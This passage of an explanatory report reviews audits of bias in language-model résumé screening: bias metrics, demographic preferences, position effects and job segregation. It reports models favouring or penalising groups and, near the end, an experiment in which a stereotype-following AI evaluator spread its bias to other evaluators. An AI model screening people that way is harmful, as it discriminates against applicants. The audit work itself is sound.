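| 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |
| 1% | 1.26% | 0.74% | 0.59 |

The ratio falls because a bell curve thins out quickly at the top, so a 2-point shift there changes the number of people who clear the cutoff by a larger proportion. The gap in percentage points shrinks at the same time, from 8 to about 0.5.

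A group can have a higher average score and still be hired less often. Suppose ten pools each contain one man and one woman, and the employer hires whoever scores higher. In nine pools the model gives the man 0.91 and the woman 0.90. In the tenth it gives the man 0.50 and the woman 0.90. Women's average score is 0.031 higher, but men get nine of the ten jobs.

*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) tested how often this kind of mismatch occurs. The researchers used ten language models (1.1 billion to 70 billion parameters) to judge whether résumés fitted four real job listings. Each simulated pool had eight candidates, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial groups, and the highest scorer got the job. They then checked whether common bias scores predicted the gap in selection rates between white men and each of the other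 groups.

| Bias score | Correlation with selection gap, résumés | Correlation with selection gap, essays |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of scores | −0.19 | 0.79 |
| Earth mover's distance of scores | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For résumés, the first three scores were almost useless as predictions of who would be selected, and they often ranked more biased models as fairer. They worked much better in a second task, grading essays. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that this is because the essay scores were more evenly distributed, while the résumé scores had more extreme outliers, like the man with 0.50 in the example. (The JSD here compares distributions of scores, not of jobs, so the result is no evidence against using JSD to measure placement.)

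The rank-biserial correlation compares each candidate in one group with each candidate in another. It equals the share of these pairs in which the first group's candidate scores higher, minus the share in which the second group's does. The concentration index for jobs ordered by pay uses the same calculation. In the example of ten pools, counting only the pairs that compete with each other, the correlation would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in men's favor. It succeeded partly because the simulated selections also depended only on rank. It could still miss a gap confined to the top few places of a long list. An auditor who knows how many people an employer will interview can avoid this problem by simulating the selection and reporting each group's selection rate.

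A score gap can also disappear when the employer asks the model for a yes or no. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. One model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 out of 100 but recommended shortlisting the candidate every time, with or without the qualifications. If a candidate's name had the same effect on the score, an audit of that model's yes-or-no answers would find no gap, while an employer that ranked candidates by score could still have a large gap in selection rates.

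### Which groups the models favor

Audits have found bias in different directions. University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) reported significant racial and gender bias in how three language models ranked résumés. There and in other early work, models often ranked candidates with White-associated names above those with Black-associated names.

Later results depend on the model, so an employer could reverse the direction of bias by changing suppliers. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job posting. The researchers gave each of 525 synthetic résumés the names of Black women, White women, Black men and White men, then checked which group was most common in the top 10% for each of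 77 postings. With Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, it was White women for 48% of postings and Black men for 4%. With Mistral's mistral-embed, it was White men for 73% and White women for 5%.

These percentages show how often a group came first, but not by how much. The leads were probably small, because even the Cohere model, which had the most statistically significant imbalances, had them in only 7% of postings. Pooling the postings for each occupation raised that figure to 45%, mainly because larger samples make small imbalances detectable. The test is also conservative, since copies of the same résumé tend to enter or miss the top 10% together.

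The largest of these audits found a fairly consistent preference for women and Black candidates. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models candidate profiles for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. Each profile stated the candidate's qualifications and demographic groups. Twenty of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further to follow instructions and human preferences. The other nine had been trained only to predict text.

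When candidates were otherwise identical, the instruction-tuned models selected women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than White candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. All 20 models favored women and 18 favored Black candidates, but some favored disabled candidates while others favored non-disabled ones.

As impact ratios, these gaps are 0.89 for men, 0.92 for White candidates and 0.94 for disabled candidates, so all three pass the four-fifths rule. But Wang and colleagues found no significant interactions between the effects, so the ratios multiply. A disabled White man would be selected at about 0.77 times the rate of a non-disabled Black woman with the same qualifications, which is below four-fifths.

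In ten pairs of models that differed only in this further training, the advantage for women and for Black candidates was about five times as large after training, and the disability penalty was 2.5 times as large. The study's title attributes these increases to alignment. However, the models without this training barely responded to anything in the profiles, and training also multiplied the weight on qualifications by between 3.4 and 4.5. Relative to qualifications, sex and race therefore came to matter only somewhat more, and disability less. An employer choosing between the two would still have good reason to prefer the trained models, because the others couldn't distinguish strong candidates from weak ones.

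Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between groups partly to training data. In the safety data for Olmo 3, a model family with fully open training data, texts advocating equality for disabled people were 34% less common than similar texts about gender and 40% less common than those about race. This explanation is plausible, but data from one model family can't establish that the shortage caused the penalty.

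The researchers also compared the models with experiments on human employers, who gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses, disabled applicants 41% fewer, and women 4% more. The models favored Black applicants, penalized disabled applicants less than the employers did, and favored women more. The comparison is approximate, because the experiments recorded employers' replies to applications, while the models evaluated profiles that explicitly stated race and disability.

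### Choosing between equal candidates

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, also found that models tended to favor women and Black candidates. They tested whether the same models could recognize the better candidate, using pairs of résumés generated from 186 real job descriptions. In some pairs, one candidate had up to three more relevant qualifications than the other, while in others the candidates had the same qualifications but belonged to different groups. The nine models could pick a candidate or abstain.

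When the candidates differed in a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one about 90% of the time and GPT-5 about 87%. Llama 3.3 70B did so 47% of the time, mostly because it abstained. When the candidates were equally qualified, abstaining was the right answer, and Llama 3.3 70B abstained 96% of the time for software engineers. A model that always abstained would look perfectly fair on equal pairs but be useless for hiring, so an audit needs both tests.

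When awards or memberships made the groups explicit, the models wrongly preferred a White man over an equally qualified candidate in 14% of comparisons, and wrongly preferred candidates from the other three groups in 24% on average. When Castleman and colleagues made the models choose, White men had the lowest selection rates overall. But GPT-5 was close to parity, and the gaps shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German.

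The gap is most likely to be large when candidates have identical qualifications, because the demographic signal is then the only meaningful difference between them. When one candidate in a pair was better qualified, the models overrated each group about equally often. The gap in a real applicant pool would therefore depend on how many candidates are nearly tied, which could be many when thousands of people apply for a popular job.

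### When the average gap is close to zero

Other audits find almost no average gap but many individual differences. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million four-sentence summaries of résumés, changing only the candidates' names. The names covered eight combinations of race and sex, and the 1,073 résumés covered 232 job titles. Average summary length differed between groups by less than one word, and average sentiment differed by at most about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

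The factual sentences also stayed largely the same. The last sentence, which assessed the candidate's fit for the job, varied more with the name, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. When another language model used the summaries to make hiring decisions, these differences made its decisions less stable but did not consistently favor any group.

Group measures can't detect the effect of a candidate's name when it helps and hurts each group equally often. Suppose changing the name reverses the decision on 50 of 1,000 résumés, 25 in each direction. The selection rates are equal, the impact ratio is 1 and mutual information (*M*) is 0, but the decision for one candidate in 20 depends on the name. The auditor can find these cases only by comparing the two versions of each résumé.

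Such reversals don't necessarily come from race or sex. Nghiem and colleagues compared the effect of changing the name with that of rerunning the model on the same name, but any change to the text, including a different name from the same group, might produce more variation than a rerun. Seshadri and colleagues addressed this by also swapping names within groups, adding typing errors and removing line breaks. Changing the demographic signal pushed 46% of résumés out of the top five on average, but changes unrelated to demographics sometimes had effects of similar size. Résumés near a cutoff are sensitive to almost any edit, and those in the top five have more room to fall than to rise.

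Seshadri and colleagues also tested summaries from six models. Mixtral 8x7B produced significant differences by race in 17% of tests of properties such as reading ease and sentiment, but differences by gender were near zero for every model. The percentage of tests with significant differences doesn't measure their size, so these results don't contradict the tiny averages Nghiem and colleagues found.

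In a study set in India, Roy and colleagues varied the surnames on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Some surnames were associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the Indian constitution protects, and others came from outside those groups. None of the four models, which included DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, showed a statistically significant average difference in scores between the two groups of surnames, but some individual scores differed widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one version of a surgeon's résumé 30 points with the surname Damor, from the protected category, and 70 with the surname Tiwari. Nemotron-3-Ultra scored a lawyer's résumé 23 points higher with the surname from the protected category.

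Roy and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results. Each résumé had 80 versions, which make 3,160 pairs, so some pairs would probably have very different scores even if caste had no systematic effect. The examples are therefore weak evidence of caste bias, but they do show that the scores are unreliable, which is a good reason not to reject someone over a few points.

The order of the résumés had a clearer effect in the same study. All four models picked the stronger of two candidates more often when that résumé came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. If an audit always put the woman's résumé second, a preference for the second position could look like a preference for women. Castleman and colleagues avoided this by randomizing the order.

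The way a model learns a candidate's group may explain some of the disagreement between audits:

| Audit | Signal of group | Direction of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Explicit statement | Towards women and Black candidates, against disabled candidates |
| Castleman and colleagues | Names, or awards and memberships | Mostly away from White men; GPT-5 near parity |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Names, sometimes with activities | Differs by model |
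| Nghiem and colleagues | Names | No consistent direction |
| Roy and colleagues | Names | No significant average gap |

The clearest preferences appear where the signal was explicit. Similarly, in Castleman and colleagues' study, models generally abstained less often when awards or memberships revealed the group than when only names did. But the audits also used different models and tasks, so the table can't show whether explicit signals have a stronger effect. If they do, the 13% advantage for women may be larger than it would be with ordinary résumés, which rarely state the applicant's sex or race.

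A model can also contain associations that don't appear in its answers. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) added a phrase stating the user's demographic group to various questions, then examined the models' internal estimates of the user's expertise. These estimates varied more between groups than the reading level of the answers did. Stating the user's occupation generally reduced the differences in reading level. A small gap on one task is therefore only weak evidence that the gap on another will be small.

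### Which jobs models give to which groups

The audits so far measure whether a model selects someone, not which job it gives them, and few report the dissimilarity index (*D*), JSD or *M* for job placement. One exception is *Who Gets the Callback?*, which reports *D* for men and women in Indian job advertisements.

Wu and colleagues used entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), but for four fictional groups. In each of 40 rounds, a language model was given a job opening and one applicant from each group, picked one, and was told whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job. The researchers sorted the jobs into four classes by how warm and how competent people expect the workers to be. Their "stratification index" subtracts the average entropy of the groups' job distributions from 2 bits, the entropy of an even spread over the four classes.

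Forty hires spread over 16 combinations of group and class will look somewhat segregated by chance, so the study included a random baseline. The last column rescales the published figures so that random assignment scores 0 and complete segregation scores 1:

| Decision-maker | Index in bits | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 0 |
| Human participants | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 | 0.65 |
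| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 | 0.90 |

The leading models segregated the groups about twice as much as people did. Within each model family, newer and larger models segregated more, even though such models usually do better on standard bias tests.

A second measure, the average JSD between pairs of groups, gave the same order: 0.29 for random assignment, 0.56 for people and 0.69 for the models. These values are harder to interpret because the paper's definition uses the divergence, but its appendix describes the measure as a Jensen-Shannon distance, which usually means the square root of the divergence. If the figures are square roots, the human value corresponds to a divergence of roughly 0.31 bits.

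The models probably did not get these preferences from their training data, because the group that got the best jobs changed from run to run. Wu and colleagues measured this change as the JSD between the same group's job distributions in different runs. It averaged 0.52 for models and 0.47 for people. An auditor who pooled the runs would see much less segregation, just as pooling can hide opposite gaps in separate positions. If each run represented a different employer, every employer could be heavily segregated while the labor market as a whole looked fairly even.

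The game encouraged this behavior because 90% of hires succeeded, so a model lost nothing by repeatedly choosing the same group for a job and gained little by trying others. Cutting the success rate to 10% reduced segregation for most models. Asking the models to be fair reduced it only sometimes, but adding a bonus for variety brought it below the random baseline for nearly all of them. The results show that a model can develop a habit of assigning groups to jobs without evidence that it helps, but not how large the effect would be with real applicants, whose résumés contain far more information. In a related experiment on placing refugees in cities, adding applicants' age and education reduced the index considerably.

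### Artificial managers and workers

In *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, Guo and Xu (2026) found similar habits forming around individuals. Their workers were copies of the same language model, identified only by number. Each round, every worker received a task from a job such as data scientist, manager or janitor, and had an 80% chance of succeeding whatever the task. The workers then received one another's results and exchanged messages. Tasks were assigned at random at first, but in some runs another copy of the model later acted as boss and assigned them after reading the history.

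At the end of each stage, the workers wrote evaluations of one another, and another model used these to list the jobs that suited each worker. The association score measures how strongly the evaluations link a worker to a job, so it reflects the worker's reputation, not how often or how well the worker did the job. In a single run, some pairs scored between 0.8 and 1.0, but the scores averaged over all runs were nearly equal, so no worker number had a built-in link to any job.

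A separate index multiplies the share of a worker's associations that fall in the strongest job category by the natural logarithm of the number of categories. Guo and Xu classified the jobs into four categories, so the index ranges from 0.35 for perfectly even associations to 1.39 for associations with a single category. The index averaged about 0.9 with an AI boss and 0.7 with random assignment.

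Chance could explain much of the 0.7. If each worker did four random tasks and the others simply remembered which ones, the strongest category would hold 53% of the associations on average, for an index of 0.74. This chance level falls as workers do more tasks, but the gap between the runs with and without a boss grew over time. That gap is therefore better evidence that the boss reinforced the associations than the level of the index is.

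The numbered workers had no sex or race, so this result concerns individuals, not demographic groups. In other runs, Guo and Xu gave the workers ages, genders and descriptions of their appearance, and the scores varied consistently across runs, from 0.06 to 0.52. Their two examples, a man's score of 0.52 for data scientist and a woman's score of 0.06 for janitor, can't be compared because the jobs are different.

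*Once Upon a Team* (2026) comes closer to studying segregation. It had language models assemble software teams and assign tasks. The candidates' pronouns and countries affected which tasks they received, even after the researchers controlled for other differences between the profiles. Comparing selection rates alone would miss this gap in placement.

### Laboratory prompts and deployed systems

All the language-model audits in this section are laboratory tests. The researchers wrote the prompts, and most of the résumés were synthetic. The audits of pymetrics and Barcelona Activa instead used records of real candidates. Stanford University (2026) reported that about 90% of employers use AI to some extent in hiring, but that there is almost no research on how it affects job seekers.

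Laboratory results may still apply to employers who use a general-purpose model without adapting it. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies do this, but reliable statistics are hard to find. Seshadri and colleagues interviewed several companies that use language models for hiring and based their test on what they learned. Even so, an employer's prompt, filters and cutoff could enlarge, remove or reverse a gap.

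Human review may not correct a biased recommendation. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose among five candidates after seeing an AI system's recommendations. They tended to follow the system's racial preferences, and when its bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations. In a survey the researchers cite, 80% of organizations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, but that review offers less protection if reviewers mostly agree with the software.

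Adding more AI reviewers may not reduce bias. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), four AI evaluators scored résumés over several rounds and saw one another's assessments. The researchers instructed one evaluator to follow demographic stereotypes. Its bias spread to the others and persisted after the researchers removed it. Mixing models from different companies did not solve the problem. Because the researchers introduced the bias deliberately, the experiment does not show how often bias enters such systems in practice.

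Vendors' audits of their own products need extra caution because the vendor has a stake in the result and often controls the data. Examples include LinkedIn's 2018 test of its reordered search results and the earlier pymetrics analysis that found no adverse impact in pooled data. Seshadri and colleagues' study is a partial case, since two of its four authors worked at Cohere, which made two of the models they tested. Cohere's embedding model was the least sensitive to changes of name but had the most frequent imbalances between groups. Its Command-R was the only summarizing model with no significant differences by race, but it was also used to generate the synthetic résumés. The researchers found similar trends with 1,175 résumés from a public dataset, which makes it less likely that the synthetic ones drove the results.
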